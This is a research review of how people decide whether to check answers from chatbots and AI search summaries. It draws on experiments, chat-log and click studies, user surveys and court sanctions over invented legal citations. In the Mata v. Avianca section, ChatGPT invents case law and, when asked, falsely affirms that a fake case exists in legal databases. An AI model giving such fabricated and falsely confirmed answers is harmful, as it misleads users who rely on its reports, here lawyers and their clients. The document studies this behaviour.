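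*Iranian scientists and French showers*, a study of how people decide which tweets to fact-check, offers evidence from outside AI. Most participants said they would check claims they suspected were fake, such as one that burkinis are banned in Morocco. When they would not check a tweet, their most common reason was that it wasn't important enough (30% of responses). Other reasons were that it was obviously false (20%) or obviously true (10%). The "obviously false" answers fit the calculation, since a reader who is sure a claim is wrong has no reason to look it up. However, the study recorded what participants said they would do, rather than logging actual checks.

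In the news experiment, which did log checks, Democrats made about 9 more checks per 100 on claims that fitted Republican views, relative to other people and claims. Republicans showed no matching effect, but only about 60 of them had the button, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. Democrats may have checked these claims because the claims surprised them or because they hoped to prove the other side wrong.

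People were about 22 percentage points less likely to check a claim they had heard before, the opposite of the pattern for surprising claims. To test whether familiarity caused this, Bodishtianu and colleagues invited participants back more than a year later and showed 111 of them both repeated and new claims. These participants were about 15 points less likely to check the repeated claims than the new ones. But the researchers had told everyone the correct answers at the end of the first session, so some people may not have checked because they remembered the answers.

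People who search because an answer surprised them may not weigh the results fairly. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elsweiler and colleagues for the finding that searchers favour results that confirm their beliefs. They also describe five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people more likely to believe false news stories. Someone who searches because an answer contradicts her beliefs may therefore stop at a page that agrees with her, even when the chatbot was right.

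Surprise helps people choose which answers to check only if wrong answers are more surprising than right ones, and a chatbot's wrong answers often are not. In the browser-extension experiment, the wrong answers were the most common misleading ones online, and people who felt more familiar with a topic agreed with them more often. One question was which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The chatbot answered the mosquito, but the right answer was a tigress from Champawat. Someone who checked only surprising answers would have accepted the mosquito without checking, though they would have looked up the tigress.

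## What logs of real use show

Logs of real use record what people did with their own questions, whereas in an experiment the researchers pick the questions and the participants know that someone will examine their answers. Researchers can see from the messages in chat logs whether a user asked the chatbot for evidence or objected to its answer, and from the web addresses in browsing logs whether a person opened a source.

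### How people reply to a chatbot

Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 exchanges, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Nearly two-thirds came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared publicly. The rest came from WildChat, whose contributors agreed to let researchers collect their ChatGPT conversations. The most recent exchanges date from October 2025.

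A language model sorted the users' messages into four groups.

| Label | What the user did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | Carried on without questioning the answer | Asks for the next step |
| Checking | Asked for evidence or confirmation without offering another answer | "What is your source?" |
| Challenging | Objected to the answer or offered a correction | "The notice says Monday" |
| Not qualifying | Replied to something else, or the answer made no claim to check | A bare "ok" |

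A message that asked for a source and also offered a correction counted as challenging. A challenge counted whether or not the user was right.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges that qualified, or about 22% of all exchanges. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat, perhaps because people like to share conversations in which a chatbot got something wrong. Challenging seems to have been a little more common than checking. After accepting one answer, users challenged the next 10.1% of the time and checked it 8.2%.

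One human reviewer, who could not see the model's labels, agreed with 92% of its "challenging" labels, 89% of its "checking" labels and 81% of its "accepting" labels. Nearly a fifth of the acceptances may therefore be mislabelled, and some of those may be checks. Nobody has estimated how many checks the model missed, or tested whether a second reviewer would agree with the first.

### Features of the answer

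Biswas and Lin then asked whether users replied differently when an answer contained a hedge, a link or some other feature. They report the results as *relative risk ratios*. Suppose users check one answer without a hedge for every seven they accept. A relative risk ratio of 1.10 for checking would mean that they check 1.1 hedged answers for every seven they accept. A ratio of 1 would mean that the hedge made no difference.

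The table gives the main ratios, and the last two columns apply them to this imaginary group of 100 answers. The ratios control for the topic and type of the user's first request, the answer's length, its position in the conversation and the model that wrote it.

| Feature of the answer | Ratio for checking | Ratio for challenging | Checks per 100 (10 without the feature) | Challenges per 100 (20 without the feature) |
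|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 1.10 | 1.04 | 10.8 | 20.4 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 (could be chance) | 1.08 | 9.5 | 21.3 |
| Mention of research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 | 11.4 | 20.7 |
| Advice to check or confirm | 1.23 | 1.24 | 11.5 | 23.2 |
| Statement of limits or conditions | 1.47 | 1.67 | 12.4 | 28.3 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 | 13.9 | 29.9 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 | 14.1 | 32.1 |

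Hedging was associated with less than one extra check per 100 answers. It was the only feature more strongly associated with checking than with challenging to a significant degree, and even that difference was small. Users did not check confidently worded answers significantly less often.

The larger ratios need more caution. Only 4,889 of the qualifying answers contained a web address, so the researchers had to use a cruder adjustment to estimate the checking ratio for web addresses, one that accounted for the platform but not the exact model. Refusals were even rarer (2,159), and much of what followed them was probably users arguing with the refusal.

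The ratios also depend on what the user wanted. A dagger in the next table marks results that remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Feature | Technical help: checking | Technical help: challenging | Seeking information: checking | Seeking information: challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 1.08 | 0.86 † | 1.08 † | 1.08 † |
| Web address | 1.62 † | 1.43 † | 1.25 | 1.23 |
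| Refusal | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.83 † | 2.93 † |

In technical help, users challenged hedged answers less often than unhedged ones, by about three per 100 answers. This may be because users have less to object to when a fix fails if the chatbot had called it only a possibility. When people were seeking information, they challenged refusals more often than other answers, by about 17 per 100, but there was no clear difference between answers with and without links.

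### The task and the conversation

Biswas and Lin trained statistical models on some conversations and tested them on others to see which information best predicts how a user will reply. They scored each model by its *AUC*, the chance that it rates a reply of a certain kind, such as a check, as more likely to be of that kind than a reply of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

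A model given only the features of the answer scored 0.551. One given only the topic and type of the first request and how far the conversation had gone scored 0.592. Adding the answer's features to the second model raised its score to 0.603, and adding all the available information raised it to 0.621. The task and the stage of the conversation were therefore better predictors than the answer's features, but neither set predicted much about an individual reply.

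Answers to technical questions may draw more scrutiny because they are easy to check. A person who asks for code can run it, and an error message shows at once that something is wrong. In the cost-benefit rule, $c$ is low and $d$ is high. In the most scrutinized tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users checked or challenged about 71% of answers or more. This group included 14.0% of the technical conversations and 12.4% of those seeking information, but only 5.2% of those about writing.

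Checks also tended to come in runs. Users checked an answer 21.9% of the time if they had checked the previous one, compared with 8.2% if they had accepted it. Most of this gap (10.8 of 13.6 points) remained when the researchers shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, so one check does little to prompt another. Instead, some conversations contain many checks, because the user is sceptical or the problem is troublesome, and the logs don't show which.

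### Naming a source without linking to it

Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of qualifying answers referred to research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Counting every kind of link or stored source raises that share to 1.46%. Answers that referred to an authority were hardly more likely than others to include a web address.

The true gap is probably smaller. The software used to detect appeals to authority was right in about two-thirds of a small sample, which would reduce 31.9% to about 21%. The records also omit some sources that users saw on screen. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's answers contain a web address, although Perplexity routinely cites web pages, and the ChatGPT and Gemini exports have no equivalent field for stored sources. The 1.33% figure therefore reflects what survives in the transcripts and probably understates how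 often people had a link to click.

In the logs, answers that made a bare appeal to authority drew slightly more checks and challenges than others, though in theory they should draw fewer checks. But the logs record only what users typed to the chatbot, so an appeal to authority could still have stopped people from searching the web.

### Finished-looking documents and code

No experiment has yet shown that polish makes people check less. The closest evidence from real use is Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026). Anthropic used its own models to look for 11 user behaviours in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an *artifact*, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

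| Share of conversations in which the user | With an artifact | Without | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 |
| Questioned the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% | −3.1 |
| Noticed that Claude lacked some context | 15.8% | 21.0% | −5.2 |
| Specified a format | 42.8% | 28.3% | +14.5 |
| Returned to refine the work | 94.1% | 84.5% | +9.7 |

People who asked for an artifact gave more instructions and refined the work more, but they questioned the result less. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of the conversations where they refined the work and in 3.2% of the others. If nothing else had differed, the extra refining would have made questioning about one percentage point more common with an artifact, but it was three points less common.

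Anthropic offers three explanations. People may see a polished product and assume it needs no further questions. They may ask for artifacts in tasks where facts matter less than looks or function, such as designing a screen. Or they may test the artifact elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

The second explanation fits the fall in fact-checking well, because the layout of an app contains few facts to check. It fits the fall in noticing missing context less well, because a tool can fail when Claude doesn't know something about the user's data. If the third explanation is right, people may even have checked artifacts more than other answers, since running a program is a better check than asking Claude whether it works. The data don't show which explanation is right, so they are only weak evidence that polish makes people less careful.

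The index also finds less checking than Biswas and Lin do. Users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations, even though a conversation offers several chances to do so. Rates from logs depend heavily on what counts as a check, which partly explains the difference. Anthropic counted checks on "facts and claims that matter", while Biswas and Lin counted any objection, including a report that a fix did not work.

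### Clicks on sources in AI search

Google now puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. They made 68,879 different searches, and Google showed a summary for 18% of them. Of these summaries, 88% cited at least three sources, but people clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to a page with a summary, compared with about 26% in the trivia experiment.

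People also clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there was none. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one. A session counted as ended if the person left the browser for five seconds or more, so the figures could include someone who left to call an office.

Summaries appear more often for long searches and questions, which might get fewer clicks even without a summary. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew's researchers controlled for the form of the search and each person's habits, and the differences in clicks remained significant. Google said Pew's original report used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land, a trade news site. One weakness is that Pew repeated the searches in April to find out which had summaries, so some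 people may have seen a different page when they searched in March.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of the summaries directly. They had 1,065 people in the United States install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. In both this group and the group that saw Google as usual, more than 95% of people noticed no change or were not sure.

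| For searches that triggered a summary | Summary visible | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per 100 searches | 38 | 61 |
| Searches with no outside click | 72% | 54% |

On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. The groups were also equally satisfied with their searches. According to PPC Land, a June 2026 revision of the paper changed these figures only slightly. The revision found a large effect on searches for information, but no clear effect when people were looking for a particular site or wanted to buy something.

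People who said they were comfortable with AI tools made about 14 fewer clicks per 100 searches than others when summaries were visible. When the extension hid the summaries, they clicked about as often as everyone else. They were probably satisfied with what the summaries told them, since they evidently had no general dislike of opening web pages.

Not all of these lost clicks would have been checks, because in an ordinary search people open a page to find the answer. But they also see where the information comes from, and may notice that the page is an advertisement or ten years old. A reader of a summary has to make a separate effort to learn this. Pew's 1% is the best measure of how often people do, though it includes people who only wanted to read more.

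In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split Google's summaries into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them, usually because the pages did not mention the point at all. Such a claim may still be true. If 1,000 people each relied on one claim, about 110 would be relying on an unsupported one. If those 110 clicked no more often than other readers, only about one of them would open a source.

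Clicks from ChatGPT are also rare. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed American households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. Households visited an outside website after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google searches. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visits to a website from it.

A ChatGPT session may involve no facts to check, such as a request for a birthday poem, and many answers in this period drew on no web pages. The rate was highest when people were also browsing sites for software developers (13.6%) or academic research (12.9%), and among the lowest when they were browsing reference sites. This suggests the kind of task matters, as it did in the chat logs. The current rate may be different, because ChatGPT now searches the web much more. Shi and colleagues cite a November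 2026 report by OpenAI that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

The same households' use of search engines may reflect another form of checking. Among 1,008 households that began to use ChatGPT regularly, searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for about the first four weeks, compared with households that started later. After 20 to 30 weeks, searches were down by about 39% of their earlier average. New users might have looked up what ChatGPT told them, then stopped as they came to trust it. But they might equally have started a project that sent them to both services. The records do not contain the prompts, so it is unclear which happened.

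### What logs leave out

The chat logs miss nearly every check that confirms an answer. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and users look up 30 of the 100 at random on other websites. They find that 27 are right and carry on, so the log shows 27 acceptances. They find that 3 are wrong, and if they all return to object, the log shows 3 challenges. The log therefore contains no sign of 27 of the 30 checks, and a reader can't tell whether the 3 objections came from checks or hunches.

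Chat logs also show how a user responded to an answer only if the user replied, so Biswas and Lin left out answers without a reply. The 28.7% therefore excludes the last answer in a conversation and every conversation with only one answer. Someone who asks for a deadline, reads "Friday" and leaves is missing from the data, although this may be the most typical way of accepting a fact.

These logs also do not record whether the chatbot was right, so they cannot show whether people check wrong answers more often than right ones. One comparison suggests that checking may not follow errors closely. In WildChat, users checked or challenged 20.1% of qualifying answers from a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of those from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a stronger model. If people mostly questioned wrong answers, they should have questioned the stronger model less often. However, users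 may have brought harder problems to GPT-4o or become more demanding by then.

The logs also leave it unclear whether hedges cause people to check. A model tends to hedge on hard questions, and people may check those answers anyway. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 hard questions and 100 easy ones, hedging 60 of the hard answers and 20 of the easy ones. Suppose also that users ignore the hedges and check 30% of the hard answers and 10% of the easy ones. They will check 20 of the 80 hedged answers (25%) and 20 of the 120 others (17%). The log would show more checking after hedges even though the hedges had no effect. Biswas and Lin account for the topic of the first message, but not for the difficulty of each question.

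Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by randomly changing what people saw in their own browsers. An extension could do the same for chatbots by adding or removing hedges in real answers and recording searches as well as replies.

### Hedges and links compared with the experiments

In both the logs and the experiments, hedges do little to make people check. The tiny rise in checking in the logs is stronger evidence of this than it seems. Hedged answers tend to be wrong more often, so we would expect people to question them more even if they ignored the hedge.

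Hedging lowered acceptance much more in the 2024 medical experiment than it appears to in the logs. In the experiment, people agreed with general hedged answers 14 points less often than with unhedged ones. At the ratios in the logs, a hedge would lower acceptance by only about one answer in 100. Several differences could explain this. The experiment forced people to choose yes or no, while a chatbot user who ignores a doubtful suggestion and asks about something else may count as accepting it. Biswas and Lin's software also treated "may be" and "I'm not sure" alike, though first-person hedges had the clearer overall effect in the experiment. In a small sample, over a quarter of the phrases the software flagged were not hedges, which would make any difference harder to detect.

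The results for links conflict more sharply. In the trivia experiment, adding sources to a bare answer made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. In the logs, users checked and challenged answers with links more often. The experiment is better evidence of cause, because the researchers decided which answers had links. In real conversations, a chatbot often gives a link because the user has just asked for one, and a user who asks for sources is already inclined to check.

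## What users say, and cases where nobody checked

Chat logs and click counts record that someone objected to an answer or opened a source, but not why, so researchers have to ask. Some have used questionnaires, and others have watched people use a chatbot and had them describe each doubt as it came up.

### Reasons for checking

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, most of them in Germany or Switzerland, open-ended questions about ChatGPT. One respondent was more likely to check an answer the more harm a mistake could do, the less they knew about the subject, and the more illogical the answer seemed. This is close to the cost-benefit rule, where harm is the loss $L$, and ignorance of the subject and an illogical answer both raise the doubt $p$. A quarter of the respondents said that whether they checked depended on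 the consequences of a mistake. They checked answers for a university essay or for work, but not for general knowledge or simple facts.

Before their experiment on confidence labels, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Respondents could pick several reasons for double-checking from a list. More than half checked to make sure the information was accurate for themselves (58.5%), and a similar share did so before sharing it with others (52.2%). Fewer checked to test how accurate the AI was (39.8%) or because the subject was important or high-stakes (38.9%).

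The most popular reason, wanting accurate information, is nearly the definition of checking, so it doesn't explain why someone checks one answer and not the next. Planning to share the answer explains more, and it fits the news experiment by Bodishtianu and colleagues, in which people checked a claim more often if they meant to discuss it with family or friends. But none of these four reasons depends on whether the answer looks wrong. A woman who checks everything she is about to send her sister will check right and wrong answers equally often. These reasons would therefore lead people to check more answers without making them better at picking out the wrong ones.

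People also seem to think stakes affect their checking more than was found in experiments, where small payments for accuracy changed checking little or not at all. Either a few cents is a poor substitute for a real loss, or people overestimate how much stakes influence them, and survey answers can't distinguish between the two.

### What makes an answer look doubtful

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, asked 12 daily chatbot users to read three long texts by a small open model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers chose subjects that most people had heard of but few knew in detail: a person, a historical event and a scientific idea. Participants highlighted whatever they doubted, then explained why and what they might do about it.

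| What they doubted | What they tended to say they would do |
|---|---|
| An exact date, number, name or place | Search the web |
| A vague or poorly explained statement | Ask the same model to explain |
| A whole passage | Ask for a new version or a summary, try another model, or give up on it |
| A point that mattered little or would be hard to settle | Leave it in doubt and read on |

People were suspicious of exact details partly because they expected a model to invent them. Such details are also quick to look up, so a precise claim raises $p$ and lowers $c$. A search engine helps less with a vague sentence, so people took their vaguer doubts back to the model that had caused them, which is the weaker kind of check.

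Participants also looked for contradictions, some of which may not have been real. One asked how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. If the text was about the Crab Nebula, both dates could be right, because astronomers recorded the exploding star in 1054 and discovered the pulsar it left behind in 1968. In that case, a participant who searched would have been checking a correct answer.

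Doubting exact details is an example of the category-based scepticism that Blanchard and colleagues describe. If models do make more mistakes in dates and names than elsewhere, this habit would make checking more selective. But Mei and colleagues asked people to look for doubtful passages, and recorded what they said they might do rather than what they did. In everyday reading, exact details can instead reassure people who aren't looking for errors, as with the invented 27% in Illingworth's summary.

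Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed checking in more natural conditions. They watched 16 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers each spend half an hour on a research task they had already planned to do with a chatbot. The participants knew the study was about looking for information, but not that it was about checking.

Knowing the subject made people check more in some cases and less in others. They checked when an answer clashed with what they knew, and relaxed when they recognised an author or a concept. They checked some claims in summaries of papers they had read before, but often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking. One participant, new to a research method, read an unfamiliar term and said, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful." This is the reverse of the rule that Ryser and colleagues'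 respondent described, but the vigilance theory predicts it for beginners, who have no belief for the answer to contradict.

References also had mixed effects. One participant liked the look of a list in academic format, while another distrusted such lists because ChatGPT had given her invented ones before. Two checked the literature when the chatbot made a bold statement, and one of them said such statements usually came without a reference. How people react to a citation therefore depends partly on whether earlier ones proved unreliable, which may be one reason experiments with links find such small average effects.

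### Reasons for not checking

Six of the 16 researchers noticed a mistake and let it pass. One saw that a summary named the model GPT-4 when the paper was about GPT-4V, a version that can read images, but decided that "it kind of doesn't matter". She did check where the paper's data came from, because she needed to know that.

Six participants said they put off checking until they were ready to use the information in their own work. This is sensible under the cost-benefit rule, since a mistake in unused notes does no harm. But they have to remember which notes they haven't checked, and the sessions were too short to show whether anyone went back to check them.

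A successful check could also lead people to stop checking. One participant checked a quotation, found both halves of it in the paper, and did not check the next two. Finding one genuine quotation is some evidence that the others are genuine, but a chatbot that invents one quotation in five will usually pass a single check.

Few of the people Ryser and colleagues surveyed explained why they did not check. One thought that ChatGPT was "reputable", and another assumed that its information came from "valid Google sources".

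F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, more than 1,000 of whom used chatbots. F-Secure sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots are risky. Users could give more than one answer to each of two questions.

| Question | Answer | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Why they don't question an answer | It sounds right | 47.3% |
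| | They use chatbots more for quick answers than careful ones | 22.6% |
| | They don't always have the time or energy | 21.8% |
| | They go with the first response | 18.8% |
| What stops them from checking | They have no reliable source to check against | 37.5% |
| | The answer is already good enough | 34.4% |
| | They can check easily | 25.6% |
| | Checking takes too long | 19.2% |
| | They don't know how | 15.4% |

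Most people who said they stop when an answer sounds right gave no other reason (61.2%). For them, $p$ is so low that they never weigh the time and effort of checking. This is a poor rule because wrong answers usually don't sound wrong. When F-Secure asked what stops people from checking, the most common response was lack of a reliable source, perhaps because the question makes people think of answers they already doubt. "They can check easily" is an odd obstacle, and some respondents may have misunderstood it.

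People who used chatbots for many kinds of task were much more likely to habitually accept whatever sounded right (59.7%) than those who kept to low-stakes tasks (28.6%). Broad users may rely on a general impression that the chatbot is good, as Sperber and colleagues would expect. Or, as F-Secure acknowledges, people who were never inclined to check may be more comfortable using a chatbot for everything. The company also claims that people check sensitive answers no more than casual ones, but its figures don't compare the two.

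The reasons people give afterwards may not be the ones that influenced them. In the browser-extension experiment by Yazan and colleagues, more than half of the people who said they checked selectively visited ordinary websites for every question or for none. Few people mentioned the warm tone that had made wrong answers more persuasive. Some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said both that they always verified answers and that they accepted summaries unchecked.

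The reasons people give for checking an AI answer are good evidence of what they notice and think they ought to do, but not of how much each factor matters. Surveys probably understate the effects of polish and tone, because readers may not notice them. Comments made during a task are more reliable than later ones, though talking through every doubt may create new ones.

### Mata v. Avianca

Lawyers who cite cases that a chatbot invented have to explain themselves to a judge, sometimes under oath and with their chat records in evidence. These incidents give more detail than a survey can, but they are a skewed sample, because they become known only when a citation is false and someone notices. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs written with AI, 900 with exact references and 100 with vague ones, and one brief in 100 of each kind contains an invented case. Nine of the ten briefs with invented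 cases would have exact references, even though exactness made no difference. So a court case can show how a failure happened, but not which features make failure more likely.

The best-documented example comes from Judge Castel's 2023 opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, in the federal court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had about 30 years' experience but practised in state courts, and his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT for the first time to look for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. When he asked it to "provide case law" and then to "show me more cases", ChatGPT responded with cases it had made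 up.

The invented cases had names, courts, dates and exact page references. Schwartz later said that the captions, the judges' names and the detailed legal analysis had convinced him. But a careful reader could have found errors in the text without looking anything up. One decision, *Varghese*, began as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turned into a claim by Anish Varghese, whose flight was overbooked. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented decision cited itself as a precedent.

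Schwartz testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine" and had never thought a case could be made up. Under the cost-benefit rule, someone who sees no chance that a case is invented has no reason to check, however much is at stake. He seems to have thought of chatbots the same way as the survey respondent who trusted ChatGPT's "valid Google sources".

But Schwartz did look for the full text of *Varghese* and couldn't find it. He told the court he had thought the case might be unpublished, under appeal or hard to access. His search had produced strong evidence of an error, and he explained it away. The chance $d$ that a check reveals an error therefore depends on what the person thinks could have gone wrong, as well as on the quality of the source. Castel could not tell whether the search came before the first filing or the second, but noted that either way Schwartz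 did not mention it when he submitted papers to the court.

A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style, "basically looking for a flow", and did not look up any of the cases. He said he had relied on Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. In May 2023 he presented this exchange to the court as evidence that ChatGPT had misled him. In June he said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake, and that the reply had confirmed his suspicion. Castel held the change of story against him. He also rejected Schwartz's claim that until early May he could not imagine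 ChatGPT inventing cases, because by then Schwartz had failed to find two of them himself and had read Avianca's brief, which listed seven that its lawyers could not locate. The reasons people give for checking or not checking an answer can be excuses, even under oath, especially when their careers are at risk.

Avianca's lawyers reported the missing cases two weeks after the filing. The court also searched and could not find several of them. Schwartz and LoDuca admitted the truth ten weeks after Avianca's brief, and Castel sanctioned them and their firm.

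### Later court cases

By 2025 it was much harder for a lawyer to believe that chatbots never invent cases, but some lawyers still cited fake ones. *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (LawFuel, July 2026) reported that lawyers for Britain's Crown Prosecution Service had cited two fake cases to the High Court.

*Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), from the Ohio Supreme Court's news service, Court News Ohio, describes a 2025 case in more detail. Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer representing a security company that was suing the city, filed a brief that cited four nonexistent cases and attributed quotations to opinions that did not contain them. The city's lawyers exposed the invented cases and quotations about two weeks later. The federal court could not locate the four cases either, and it found that she had also misrepresented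 seven others.

When the court told her to produce them, Wilson sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four. At a hearing, she offered three cases with different dates or courts, or slightly different names. She did not admit using AI until the judge asked. The federal court fined her $7,500, and in November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely for this and for misconduct in other clients' cases.

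Court News Ohio doesn't say why Wilson hadn't checked the citations, but the cost of checking is an unlikely reason. Suppose looking up a case takes two minutes of a lawyer's time, worth $10 at $300 an hour, and always shows whether the case exists. With a $7,500 fine at stake, the search is worthwhile if the chance of a fake is more than about 1 in 750, even without counting the harm to the client. But Wilson had also neglected other clients, so her case may be better evidence about one lawyer's habits than about AI citations.

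However, a quick search would have exposed only the four invented cases. Someone had to read the other seven to find out that she had misdescribed them. A false claim can therefore pass the easiest check if it cites a real case.

In other cases, people may have assumed that a colleague had done the checking. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the court discovered the invented authorities. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third, the local counsel, took responsibility for the errors but said he had received the filing at the last minute. Like LoDuca, he was responsible for a document that other lawyers had sent him. In July 2026, Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* reported a ruling that lawyers cannot leave citation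 checks to their assistants.

Knowing the risk is not always enough either. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a post on his blog about chatbot failures, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had written rules on AI, and over 200 staff had taken training. The lawyer filed a brief that cited real cases but contained quotations that did not exist. When he learned of the error, he removed the quotation marks and refiled, but the brief still misdescribed the judges' decisions. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.
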